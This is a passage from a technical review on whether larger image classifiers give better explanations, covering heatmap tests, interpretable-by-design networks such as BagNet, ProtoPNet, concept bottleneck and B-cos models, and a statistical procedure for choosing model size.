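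*Beyond the Black Box* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2024), an earlier and smaller study by the same authors, reached a similar conclusion. They trained four ResNets on the same number of lung X-rays and expected explanations to get worse as the networks grew, but only one of their 12 tests found a significant difference. On images with COVID-19, the saliency maps had an RRA of 0.199 for ResNet-18 and 0.175 for ResNet-101. Accuracy also fell with depth, from 98.4% to 95.9%, or from 7 mistakes to about 18 on 437 test images. However, each network was trained only once, and the fall did not recur in the 2026 study, where all four ResNets had an AUC of at least 0.99 on this task.

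AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

### Good diagnoses with badly placed heatmaps

On the pneumothorax X-rays, most of the convolutional networks had an AUC of about 0.86, but RRA ranged from 0.009 to 0.033 across all networks and methods. ResNet-18 did as well as ResNet-101 on both measures. ViT-L/16 took about ten times as long to train as ResNet-18 and had a lower AUC, 0.80.

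These scores are close to zero, but a random heatmap would score only about 0.014, because the masks cover 1.4% of the image on average. The best result, 0.033 for DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169 with saliency maps, is more than twice that. Most of the Grad-CAM scores are about the same as chance.

One possible reason is that the networks learned a shortcut. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by putting a tube into the chest, so a network could learn to recognise the tube rather than the condition of the lung. Cedro and Chlebus raise the possibility that the networks relied on imaging artefacts, but they did not test it. One could test this directly by hiding the marked region and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

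Another reason is that the test is very hard to pass with a coarse heatmap. The average mask has about 709 pixels, while a single Grad-CAM cell in a ResNet covers 1,024. Even if a network relied on exactly the right part of the image, its heatmap would spill over the mask's edges. Coarseness can't explain all the low scores, because saliency maps and integrated gradients work pixel by pixel and also scored very low. But gradients at single pixels are noisy, and a few stray bright pixels are enough to spoil a score based on the 709 brightest pixels.

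Whatever the cause, neither a high AUC nor a larger network guaranteed a heatmap that a radiologist could use. A hospital that wants usable heatmaps has to test them separately.

### Evidence that explanations improve

Other studies have found better explanations in more advanced networks. *Grad-CAM++* (2017), which introduced a refinement of Grad-CAM, includes one of the earliest comparisons. Its "average drop" measures how much confidence a classifier loses when given only the part of the picture that the heatmap highlights. A lower drop is better, because it means the heatmap kept more of what the network needs. On ImageNet the drop was 28% to 31% for ResNet-50, 36% to 47% for VGG-16 and 62% to 83% for AlexNet. The drop was lower for the more accurate networks but did not follow size, since VGG-16 is the largest of the three and ResNet-50 the smallest.

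For *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026), Göller, Amjad and colleagues trained VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T from scratch on each of ten separate 80-class subsets of ImageNet. For each of three subsets, they analysed ten versions of each network, saved as its accuracy rose from about 10% to 80%. This gave 90 networks to explain.

They used Grad-CAM and CRAFT. CRAFT breaks a layer's activity into recurring patterns, called concepts, and estimates how much each contributes to the decision. To measure faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects what the network uses, they removed the concepts CRAFT ranked highest and recorded how much the predictions worsened. In one version they also retrained the network without those concepts.

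As ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T became more accurate, their CRAFT explanations became clearly more faithful, while the faithfulness of VGG-16's explanations stayed low. VGG-16 had simpler explanations, with its Grad-CAM heat concentrated in fewer places, and ConvNeXt-T had the most scattered heatmaps.

Göller and colleagues attribute this to architectural complexity, meaning features such as residual connections and modern normalisation. VGG-16, the least complex of the three networks in this sense, has about five times as many parameters as ResNet-50 or ConvNeXt-T. Their results could therefore also be read as showing that the largest network had the least faithful explanations and the simplest ones. Neither reading is safe, because the three networks differ in nearly every way.

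The results also depend on the explanation method. Faithfulness improved only with CRAFT, as Grad-CAM showed no consistent trend in any network. The networks differed in simplicity only under Grad-CAM, since CRAFT's explanations were about equally complicated for all three. Under small changes to the input, VGG-16 had the least stable Grad-CAM heatmaps and the most stable CRAFT ones. According to the paper's summary, explanations for the two modern networks become steadier and depend more on learned weights as training proceeds, but most of the paper's measurements show the opposite. Heatmaps generally became more sensitive to small changes as accuracy rose, and CRAFT's explanations for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T came to depend less on the weights.

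The clearest case of explanations improving with depth uses words instead of heatmaps. In *Language Model as Visual Explainer*, Yang and Wang (2024) asked a language model to list the visual attributes of each class, such as a dog's floppy ears, and arrange them in a tree from general to specific. They collected pictures of every attribute and ran them through the classifier. To explain a new image, their method finds the attributes whose pictures the classifier represents most similarly to the new one. They scored the explanations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a tree of attributes that people had checked for that image.

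| Network, trained on ImageNet | Explanation score | Score of a random part of the tree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.9 | 22.5 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 25.1 | 23.7 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 26.0 | 24.6 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 26.5 | 24.9 | 1.6 |
| ViT-T/16 | 15.9 | 15.1 | 0.8 |
| ViT-S/16 | 25.7 | 24.2 | 1.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 27.0 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 29.3 | 27.3 | 2.0 |

Yang and Wang conclude that larger networks in the same family allow better explanations. The scores rise at every step on ImageNet, and from ResNet-20 to ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, however, ResNet-34 scored 32.1 and the larger ResNet-50 scored 31.1.

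Most of the ImageNet gain appears to come from accuracy. The tree always belongs to the class that the network predicted, so a wrong prediction leads to the wrong tree. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-101, the explanation score rose 2.6 points, but the score for a random part of the tree rose 2.4. In the same paper, a ResNet-50 that had learned its features without labels reached 69.2% accuracy and an explanation score of 23.7, close to ResNet-18, which has fewer than half the parameters and reached 69.8% and 23.9. Still, the difference from the random baseline grows slowly with size, most clearly in the transformers, so a small benefit of size may remain.

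### Large networks that need few pixels

Another way to study a decision is to ask how little of the image a network needs. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, looked for the smallest set of pixels that makes a classifier give its original answer when everything else is blank. They used a program called ReX, which treats the classifier as a black box:

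1. It divides the image into four parts, blanks out different combinations of them and records which combinations keep the original answer.
2. It divides the parts that matter into smaller ones and repeats the test.
3. It starts again from other random divisions, 20 times by default, and ranks every pixel by how much it contributed.
4. It adds pixels to a blank image in that order until the original answer returns.

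Finding the smallest set would take too much computation, so the program only approximates it. Unlike a heatmap, though, the result is guaranteed to contain enough pixels for the classifier. Kelly and colleagues ran the program on 15 networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

| Networks, three of each | Share of the image needed | Accuracy on 500 labelled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 23–25% | 80–84% |
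| ResNet-152 | 13–14% | 83–84% |
| ViT-Large and ViT-Huge | 10–16% | 87–90% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Large and Huge | 5–8% | 88–89% |
| EVA-02 Large and EVA Giant | 5–7% | 89% |

The larger and more accurate networks usually needed less of the image. EVA Giant, with about a billion parameters, needed 5.4%. Size does not explain all the differences, because both versions of ViT-Huge needed more pixels than ViT-Large. Networks needed slightly more pixels, an extra 2.6% of the image, for pictures they got wrong than for those they got right.

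Kelly and colleagues call the large networks "myopic" and suggest that such small sets may be a sign of overfitting. But a network that still recognises a peacock from a twentieth of the pixels may instead be more robust, since an almost blank picture is unlike anything in ordinary training. Training could also explain part of the gap, because ConvNeXt-V2 and EVA networks were pre-trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures and so had already seen many incomplete ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations from an effect of size.

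A small set of pixels may not be a good explanation for a person. The best networks all classified one picture labelled "grey fox" as "hyena", and the pixels they needed left out the black-striped tail that people would use to identify the animal. The networks also relied on different pixels. On pictures that all of them classified correctly, the sets for EVA Giant and the best ConvNeXt overlapped by 0.29 on average, on a scale from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical sets). The average for EVA Giant and Inception was 0.14.

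### Why the studies disagree

The scores measure different things, and the networks differ in more than size.

| Study | Parameters (millions) | What a good score means | Result for larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 7–89 | People can tell which picture excites a unit | No better, newest designs slightly worse |
| Cedro and Chlebus, 2026 | 7–303 | The hottest pixels lie in a region that people marked | No consistent change |
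| Göller and colleagues | 26–138 | Removing the highlighted concepts damages the prediction | The largest network did worst |
| Yang and Wang, ResNets on ImageNet | 12–45 | The attributes match a list that people checked | Better, nearly all of it through accuracy |
| Kelly and colleagues | up to about 1,000 | Few pixels are enough for the original answer | Usually fewer, but not among the ViTs |

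The most important difference is whether a test measures agreement with people or with the network. Suppose a classifier detects a pneumothorax by spotting a chest tube. A heatmap that highlights the tube accurately explains the decision and would do well on a removal test like that of Göller and colleagues, but its RRA would be near zero because the tube lies mostly outside the mask. A heatmap that highlights the collapsed lung would score well on RRA and mislead the doctor. A low RRA can therefore mean either a bad heatmap or a good heatmap of a bad classifier.

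Masks also have the weakness that they mark where a disease or an animal is, while useful evidence can lie elsewhere, so a classifier can rely on pixels outside the mask without having learned anything wrong. For example, a collapsed lung can push the heart to one side, which a radiologist would note. The low overlap that Kelly and colleagues found between pixel sets also suggests that several parts of a picture can each be enough for a correct answer, so no single region is the one a network ought to use.

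Larger networks in one family are often more accurate, so the effects of size and accuracy are hard to separate. The ResNet-18 and the label-free ResNet-50 in Yang and Wang's results come closest to a controlled comparison. They differ in size but hardly in accuracy, and their explanations scored about the same. In most of the other comparisons, the networks also differ in design, training data or both.

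Few of these studies measured whether an explanation helps anyone. Zimmermann and colleagues tested people, but on predicting the responses of individual units, which is different from judging a diagnosis. Cedro and Chlebus recommend studies with radiologists for this reason. They also left out networks that are interpretable by design, where the explanation is part of the decision and a second method doesn't have to reconstruct it.

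## 2018 to 2026: interpretable designs and the choice of model size

Networks that are interpretable by design may be less accurate than ordinary ones, and the gap depends partly on their size.

### Rudin's argument and the objections to it

The best-known case for such models is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She argued that people making high-stakes decisions, such as granting parole or diagnosing disease, should use an interpretable model instead of a black box with an explanation added afterwards.

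Rudin's first reason is that a post-hoc explanation only approximates the black box. If it matched perfectly, nobody would need the black box, so it must be wrong for some inputs, and users can't tell which. An explanation can also predict the black box's answers well from features that the black box does not use. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that race correlates with age and criminal history, so the simple model could use race to predict the scores of a program that does not use it. Heatmaps show where the evidence for a class is in an image, but not how the network uses it. In Rudin's example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on one photograph of a dog look almost the same.

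She also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful variables. On data from a Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained much more from interpreting the results than from changing the algorithm, because interpretation helped them find errors in the data.

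Rudin explains why accurate and simple models might be common with the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy is close to the best. Limited data is rarely enough to identify one best model. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. She therefore proposes that no one should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the rule would require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

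The Rashomon argument gives a reason to expect that a good interpretable model exists, but it doesn't show how to find one. It is also hardest to apply to images, because a short list of pixels doesn't explain a classification and, as Rudin acknowledges, there is no clear definition of interpretability for images. Her evidence for images is a prototype network that she describes as about as accurate as the black-box model it was based on.

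*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) responds to Rudin with measurements. Its most accurate black box had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an interpretable model that adds up one curve per variable. The study then turned each explanation method into a predictor and measured how much accuracy it lost compared with the black box. The loss was small, so a user could keep the more accurate model and still learn most of what the interpretable one would have shown. The study acknowledges that an unfaithful explanation might also predict well. It also illustrates Rudin's concern that an explanation tool is a second thing to debug. The obvious way to read the output of LIME, a popular explanation method, reversed every explanation, and the developers noticed only during testing.

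Another objection is that a model built to be interpretable may not be, because people can inspect its whole calculation and still misunderstand what each step means. The main interpretable designs for images differ in how far they avoid this problem.

### BagNet

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, changed ResNet-50 so that each output of the last convolutional layer depends on only a small square of the image. They did this by replacing many 3x3 filters with 1x1 filters, which don't widen the area a unit responds to. Their network, BagNet, classifies an image in three steps:

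1. It turns each patch, which is 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, into 2,048 numbers.
2. A linear classifier gives the patch a score for every class.
3. The network averages each class's scores over all the patches and turns the averages into probabilities.

A map of the patch scores is therefore the calculation itself and not an approximation of it.

BagNet reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, the latter about the same as AlexNet. ResNet-50 reaches 92.5%, so the best BagNet makes about two thirds more errors. It is also slower, at 155 images per second against 570, because it keeps the grid large through more of its layers.

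The patch scores revealed habits that accuracy figures don't show. BagNet often recognised a tench, a large fish, by human fingers on a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera. It identified book jackets mainly by their text, so it confused them with T-shirts and websites. The design also ignores how parts fit together, so five separate wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a picture of a whole bicycle.

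Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary networks add up patches in this way. They masked several parts of an image, first one at a time and then together, and compared the sum of the separate effects with the combined effect. The two are equal in a BagNet if the parts are far enough apart. In VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks, so a sum over small patches describes those networks less well.

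### ProtoPNet and its successors

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, the prototype network that Rudin cites. It compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes the process:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch.
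2. Each class has several prototypes, which are vectors of the same kind. Training matches each prototype to the nearest patch in a training image, so that a person can look at it.
3. For a new image, the network measures the squared distance from each prototype to every patch and turns the smallest distance into a similarity score, s_j.
4. It weights the similarities and adds them up for each class:

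score of class c = Σ_j w_cj × s_j

For a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the explanation might be that its head, throat and feathers resemble those of three sparrows in the training set.

Chen and colleagues reported accuracy comparable to that of the same network without prototypes, but later tests showed a larger drop in accuracy. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable designs with an ordinary ConvNeXt-T on images of birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers.

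| Network | Birds | Cars | Pets | Dogs | Flowers | Average difference from ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 84.2% | 87.8% | 91.0% | 85.3% | 95.6% | – |
| ProtoPNet (2019) | 79.2% | 86.1% | 80.9% | 77.4% | 92.1% | −5.6 |
| PIP-Net (2023) | 84.3% | 88.2% | 92.0% | 80.8% | 91.8% | −1.4 |
| LucidPPN (2025) | 81.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% | 79.5% | 95.0% | −0.8 |
| OPAL (2026) | 85.6% | 90.3% | 92.8% | 86.9% | 96.1% | +1.6 |

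OPAL, the team's design, gives each class its own five channels. At each grid position, a softmax across all classes' channels prevents the position from strongly supporting several parts at once. The network keeps each channel's highest value, scales the resulting vector to length 1, and picks the class with the nearest reference vector, which stays fixed during training.

The gain in accuracy has little to do with interpretability. When Carretero and colleagues kept the reference vectors but removed the competition and the selection of a single position, the network still beat ConvNeXt-T by an average of 1.3 points. An ordinary classifier could use the same vectors. A fairer conclusion is that the interpretable part of OPAL reduces accuracy very little.

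Carretero and colleagues also added OPAL to three sizes each of ResNet, EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt. It matched or beat the ordinary network in 39 of 45 comparisons and was never more than one point worse. Going from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B, which has three times the parameters, raised average accuracy by 1.3 points with OPAL but lowered it by 0.3 points without it. The drop came mostly from cars, where the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 82.1%. All sizes used the same 30-pass training recipe, which may have suited the larger network badly.

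Prototypes have two weaknesses that accuracy does not measure. The first, noted by Brendel and Bethge, is that two patches can be close in a network's feature space without looking alike to a person. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* addresses this by adding post-hoc explanations of the prototypes to a network designed to need none. The second is that in most convolutional networks each position of the last grid responds to much of the image, so a box drawn around a bird's throat does not prove that only the throat mattered.

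### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts attributes that people have named, such as "curved beak", and then predicts the class from those attributes alone:

concept scores = g(image), class = f(concept scores)

A user can read the scores and correct a wrong one, and the model then updates its class prediction. Early versions needed people to label the attributes. Newer ones ask a language model for a list of concepts and use an image-text model such as CLIP to score them.

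*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compared concept bottleneck models with a linear probe on the same frozen network. With a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, the probe scored 91.3% and the concept model 82.3%. Distilling the probe's answers into the concept model raised its score to 85.5%. On a harder test with 365 kinds of scene, the probe scored 47.3% and the distilled concept model 35.4%.

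The gap depends heavily on the other networks involved. When Tapli and colleagues used SigLIP to score the concepts, the gap on the 100 classes shrank to 1.2 points. With Meta's Perception Encoder in place of ResNet-50, it was 0.4 points, with the probe at 96.6% and the concept model at 96.1%. The relative gap changed less, as the concept model still made 12% more errors than the probe, compared with 14% more for ResNet-50.

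Other recent results are similar. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, extracted concepts from CLIP's features and rebuilt each image's features from a few of those concepts. Their average accuracy over 11 datasets was 87.0%, against 87.4% for a linear probe. They beat the probe by 0.6 points on ImageNet and trailed it by 1.8 points on pictures of skin lesions. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports an average gap of 3.45%. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports matching or beating a black-box teacher on six datasets. On five of them, it used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear probe on the same features. On the sixth, a skin-lesion dataset, it needed half of all the active features.

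These small gaps are less reassuring than they look. Many recent concept models calculate the concepts with one matrix, W_c, and the classes with another, W_f:

class scores = W_f × (W_c × features) = (W_f × W_c) × features

The two matrices multiply into one, so with enough concepts the model can behave like an ordinary linear probe, whatever the concepts are. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law, the linear model still scored over 85% on the 100 ImageNet classes. After they added a ReLU step between two layers of the concept predictor, accuracy depended on the concepts, and irrelevant ones lowered it by about 25 points.

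A concept score can also carry information that its name does not suggest. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, studied the field's standard dataset, 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Most studies give every photograph of a species the same 112 attributes, even if the bird's legs are out of view. These labels agree with what annotators saw in the individual photographs for only 82% of the image-attribute pairs. A network can match the labels much more often than that only by recognising the species and inferring its usual attributes.

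Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the annotators' own labels for each photograph, and the best one identified the species with 37.5% accuracy. Published concept models exceed 70%. To find the source of the extra accuracy, the team used BagNet to limit how much of the image each concept score could depend on, then trained a linear classifier to identify the species from the scores alone.

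| Network that predicts the concepts | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, wide view | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 76.2% | 16% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores carried roughly as much information about the species as the annotators' labels. Most of the wider network's advantage therefore came from visual context beyond a small patch. A network could exceed 37.5%, because only one person labelled each photograph, some labels were wrong, and a network may detect gradations that yes-or-no labels omit. Very small patches also miss real evidence, such as the shape of a wing.

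Even when its scores came from small patches, the network trained on species-wide labels frequently judged body, wing and tail attributes from the bird's head, which identifies the species best. Saralajew and colleagues also tested a concept embedding model, a popular variant that gives each concept a list of numbers as well as a score. Blurring the body part that an attribute describes lowered the attribute's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. A user who corrects such a model's score for "curved beak" may be changing evidence about the species in general.

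### B-cos networks

B-cos networks keep the usual layers but change the arithmetic of each unit. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, give the formula

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × (ŵ · x)

where x is the unit's input, w its weights and ŵ the weights scaled to length 1. The cosine measures how closely x and w point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. If B is 1, the unit is an ordinary linear one. With B at 2 and an input of length 1, a cosine of 0.9 gives an output of 0.81 and a cosine of 0.3 gives 0.09. The linear unit would give 0.9 and 0.3. Poor matches thus count for much less, and a unit can respond strongly only if its weights resemble its input. Training therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that people can recognise.

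For any one image, the whole network also reduces to a single matrix:

class scores = W(x) × x

B-cos convolutional networks have no constant terms, so the class score is exactly the sum of each pixel's contribution. In B-cos vision transformers, the position embeddings also contribute to the score.

*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) compares B-cos networks with ordinary ones on ImageNet. After 90 passes through the data, the B-cos version was less accurate than the ordinary one by 0.2 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 1.7 for ResNet-152. With a modern 600-pass recipe, the gaps were 1.4 and 2.1 points, and the gap for ConvNeXt-T was 5.0. ConvNeXt's designers had tuned the recipe for the ordinary version, so a recipe tuned for B-cos might narrow that gap.

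B-cos vision transformers were less accurate than ordinary ones, but the gap shrank as the networks grew, from 10.3 points for ViT-Ti to 5.2 for ViT-S, 0.9 for ViT-B and 0.7 for ViT-L. Moving from ViT-Ti to ViT-L added 15 points to the accuracy of the B-cos version and 5.5 to that of the ordinary one. Someone who needs an interpretable transformer may therefore have more reason to choose a large one than someone who does not.

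To test the explanations, the study arranged nine images of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive evidence for a class fell on the right image. Shading the grid evenly would score 11%. The B-cos ResNet-50 scored 90%, and integrated gradients applied to an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 27%. Size made little difference, with 87% for ResNet-18 and 91% for ResNet-152. The test does not measure whether people understand the explanations.

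Until 2024, B-cos networks had to be trained from scratch. Arya and colleagues observed that an ordinary network is a B-cos network with B set to 1 and some constant terms. They took trained networks, raised B to 2, removed the constants and fine-tuned. The converted networks matched the accuracy of B-cos networks trained from scratch, and got there 4.7 times faster for DenseNet-121 and 9 times faster for ViT-S. They were often more accurate than the original networks. The team also converted CLIP, which makes the method practical for models that few teams have the resources to train. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) extended the design to networks that process graphs.

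### The price of each design

The table compares each design with an ordinary network of similar size. The concept models' baselines are linear probes on the same frozen network, and the ResNet-50 figure in the first row comes from a different training run.

| Design | Test | Ordinary network | Interpretable network | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | ImageNet top-5, ResNet-50 | 92.5% | 87.6% | −4.9 |
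| ProtoPNet | Five datasets, ConvNeXt-T | 88.8% | 83.1% | −5.6 |
| OPAL | Five datasets, ConvNeXt-T | 88.8% | 90.3% | +1.6 |
| Tapli and colleagues' distilled concept model | 100 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 85.5% | −5.8 |
| Gong and colleagues' concept model | 11 datasets, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.4% | 87.0% | −0.4 |
| B-cos | ImageNet top-1, ResNet-50, 90 passes | 76.1% | 75.9% | −0.2 |
| B-cos | ImageNet top-1, ConvNeXt-T, 600 passes | 82.5% | 77.5% | −5.0 |

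Rudin's claim that interpretability need not reduce accuracy in computer vision was optimistic for the prototype networks of 2018 and is more plausible for the designs of 2026. But the designs provide different kinds of explanation. BagNet and convolutional B-cos networks show exactly how much each patch or pixel contributes, but not what the evidence means. Concept models describe the evidence in words, though the description may not be accurate.

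### A procedure for choosing a size

The following procedure works for ordinary and interpretable networks alike:

1. Fix the constraints before training anything. They include the time allowed per image on the device that will run the classifier, its memory, the number of images per year, the cost of a mistake, and whether a person must check the reasons.
2. Train two or three sizes of one family with the same recipe, starting from pre-trained weights if they exist, and repeat each with three to five random seeds. Adjust the regularisation for each size.
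3. Plot accuracy against measured time or money per image, with a separate point for each seed.
4. Test the explanations at every size, if anyone will rely on them.
5. Move up a size only if the gain is larger than the measurement error and worth more than it costs.

For a high-stakes task, Rudin's proposal adds an interpretable network of each size to the second step, so the plot shows how much accuracy the interpretable networks lose on that data.

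For the fourth step, a better test than whether a heatmap looks sensible is to hide the region it highlights in one copy of the image, hide a random region of the same size in another, and compare how much the prediction changes. The people who will use the explanations should also try them on cases that the classifier gets wrong. These checks are needed even when accuracy is high. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study with human participants, found features of large pre-trained vision models less interpretable than those of older supervised networks of the same size, and performance on other tasks did not predict the difference.

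The fifth step requires a dollar value for each mistake. If a classifier processes 100,000 images a year, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy prevents 1,000 mistakes. If each mistake costs $5 to correct, the gain is worth $5,000 a year, which doesn't justify a larger network that costs $20,000 more to run. If each mistake costs $500, the gain is worth $500,000, or 25 times the extra cost.

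### An example with 400 test images

Suppose that a small classifier gets 380 of 400 test images right, or 95%. The standard error of an accuracy p on n images is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400) ≈ 1.1 percentage points

Another set of 400 similar images would therefore typically give a score about a point higher or lower. A model ten times larger scores 96%, which means 16 errors instead of 20. If the two models were tested on separate sets of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points, so two equally good models would differ by a point or more about half the time.

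Testing both models on the same images gives a sharper comparison, because images that both get right or both get wrong do not count towards the difference. Only the images on which the models disagree matter. Suppose that both miss the same 15 images, the small model alone misses 5, and the large model alone misses 1. With b and c for the two kinds of disagreement,

standard error of the difference ≈ √(b + c) / n = √6 / 400 ≈ 0.6 points

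which is less than half the figure for separate test sets.

The paired result is still inconclusive. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and six tosses split 5 to 1 or more unevenly about 22% of the time, by an exact form of McNemar's test. Even if the large model had corrected four errors and introduced none, the probability would be 12.5%. With no new errors, it would have to correct six, a gain of 1.5 points, for the probability to fall below the customary 5%.

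The disagreements could also be more evenly split, with 12 images missed only by the small model and 8 only by the large one. The totals would still be 20 and 16 errors, but the standard error would be 1.1 points and the result would look like chance. Telling these cases apart requires the list of individual errors, because the accuracy figures are the same in both.

More test images would settle the question. If the models disagree on 1.5% of images, as in the first case, a paired test needs about 1,200 images to detect a real one-point gain four times out of five. Testing the models on separate sets would take about 6,700 images for each model. Labelling another 800 images may cost less than running a model ten times larger for a year.

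These calculations assume independent images. If 40 patients each contribute ten similar scans, the effective sample size is closer to 40 than to 400, and the test should treat each patient as one observation. A paired test also compares only two trained networks. Repeating the training and the test with several random seeds shows whether the larger size helps or the difference came from chance in one training run.

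### A large model's accuracy at a lower cost

Distillation is one way to get most of a large model's accuracy at a lower running cost. A cascade is another. It keeps a small and a large network but sends only hard images to the large one. The small network classifies every image, and if its confidence is below a threshold, the large network classifies the image again. The average cost is

cost per image = cost of the small network + r × cost of the large network

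where r is the share of images passed on. If the large network costs ten times as much as the small one and receives 15% of the images, the average is 1 + 0.15 × 10 = 2.5 units, a quarter of the cost of using the large network for everything.

In the example, the cascade could send the 60 images on which the small model is least confident to the large model. If these include four of the five images that only the large model gets right, and not the one that only the small model gets right, the cascade makes 16 errors, the same as the large model. If the small model is confident about the images it misclassifies, the cascade is no more accurate than the small model alone. The small model's confidence has to be lower on its mistakes than on its correct answers, but it doesn't have to be well calibrated. The confidence threshold should be chosen on validation images, because choosing it on the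 test images would make the cascade look better than it is.

A cascade takes longer than the large network alone on a hard image (11 units of time in this example), so it suits bulk processing better than tasks with a strict time limit for each image. A reviewer also has two networks to check, and the larger one handles the difficult cases, for which people most want an explanation. Where an explanation is essential, an interpretable small network could pass its uncertain cases to a person instead.

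### Explanations after distillation

A student network that matches its teacher's accuracy may reach its answers differently. In *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024) used 50 ImageNet classes to distill a ResNet-50 into a MobileNetV3-Small, which has a tenth of the parameters. They varied the proportions of the training signal that came from the teacher and from the labels, and trained five students for each mixture.

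The teacher scored 81.5%, and the students averaged between 80.5% and 84.4%. The most accurate students learned from the teacher alone. But when Wilfling and colleagues graded heatmaps from Grad-CAM and three variants, the teacher did better than the students on three of four measures. Two of these checked whether the heat fell on the object, and the third checked whether removing the hottest pixels hurt the prediction most. Among the students, those trained without a teacher generally had the best heatmaps.

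The experiment shows that distillation can raise accuracy and worsen heatmaps at the same time. It used one pair of networks and a small dataset, so it can't establish how large the effect usually is.

*Good Teachers Explain* (2024) tries to prevent this by training the student to match the teacher's explanations as well as its outputs. The explanations are either Grad-CAM heatmaps or those built into B-cos networks. The study reports that this brings students closer to their teachers in various settings. One test checked whether students of a teacher that relied on the right parts of the image would do the same when their own training data were biased. A team that needs explanations from a distilled network should either train it in this way or test its explanations as if it were a new model, because good heatmaps from the teacher don't guarantee good ones from the student.

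### When the larger model is the right choice

A larger network is most likely to be worthwhile when the task has many classes with hundreds of examples each, or when users will send unusual photographs of familiar objects. It also makes sense when mistakes have serious consequences and there are few images to process. A hospital that reads 5,000 scans a year can use a network that takes a second per scan, but a phone that analyses 30 video frames a second can't.

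A large network can also be useful as a teacher for a smaller network, even if only the smaller one is deployed. One large frozen network shared by twenty tasks may need less computation than twenty small networks, because the shared part, which takes the most computation, runs only once per image.

If a person has to check the reasons for a classifier's predictions, a larger network must also pass the explanation tests applied to the smaller one. With B-cos transformers, a large network may be the only one accurate enough to use. On a chest X-ray task where ResNet-18 is as accurate as ResNet-101 and its heatmaps are no worse, ResNet-18 is the better choice, and the money saved could pay for more labelled scans.
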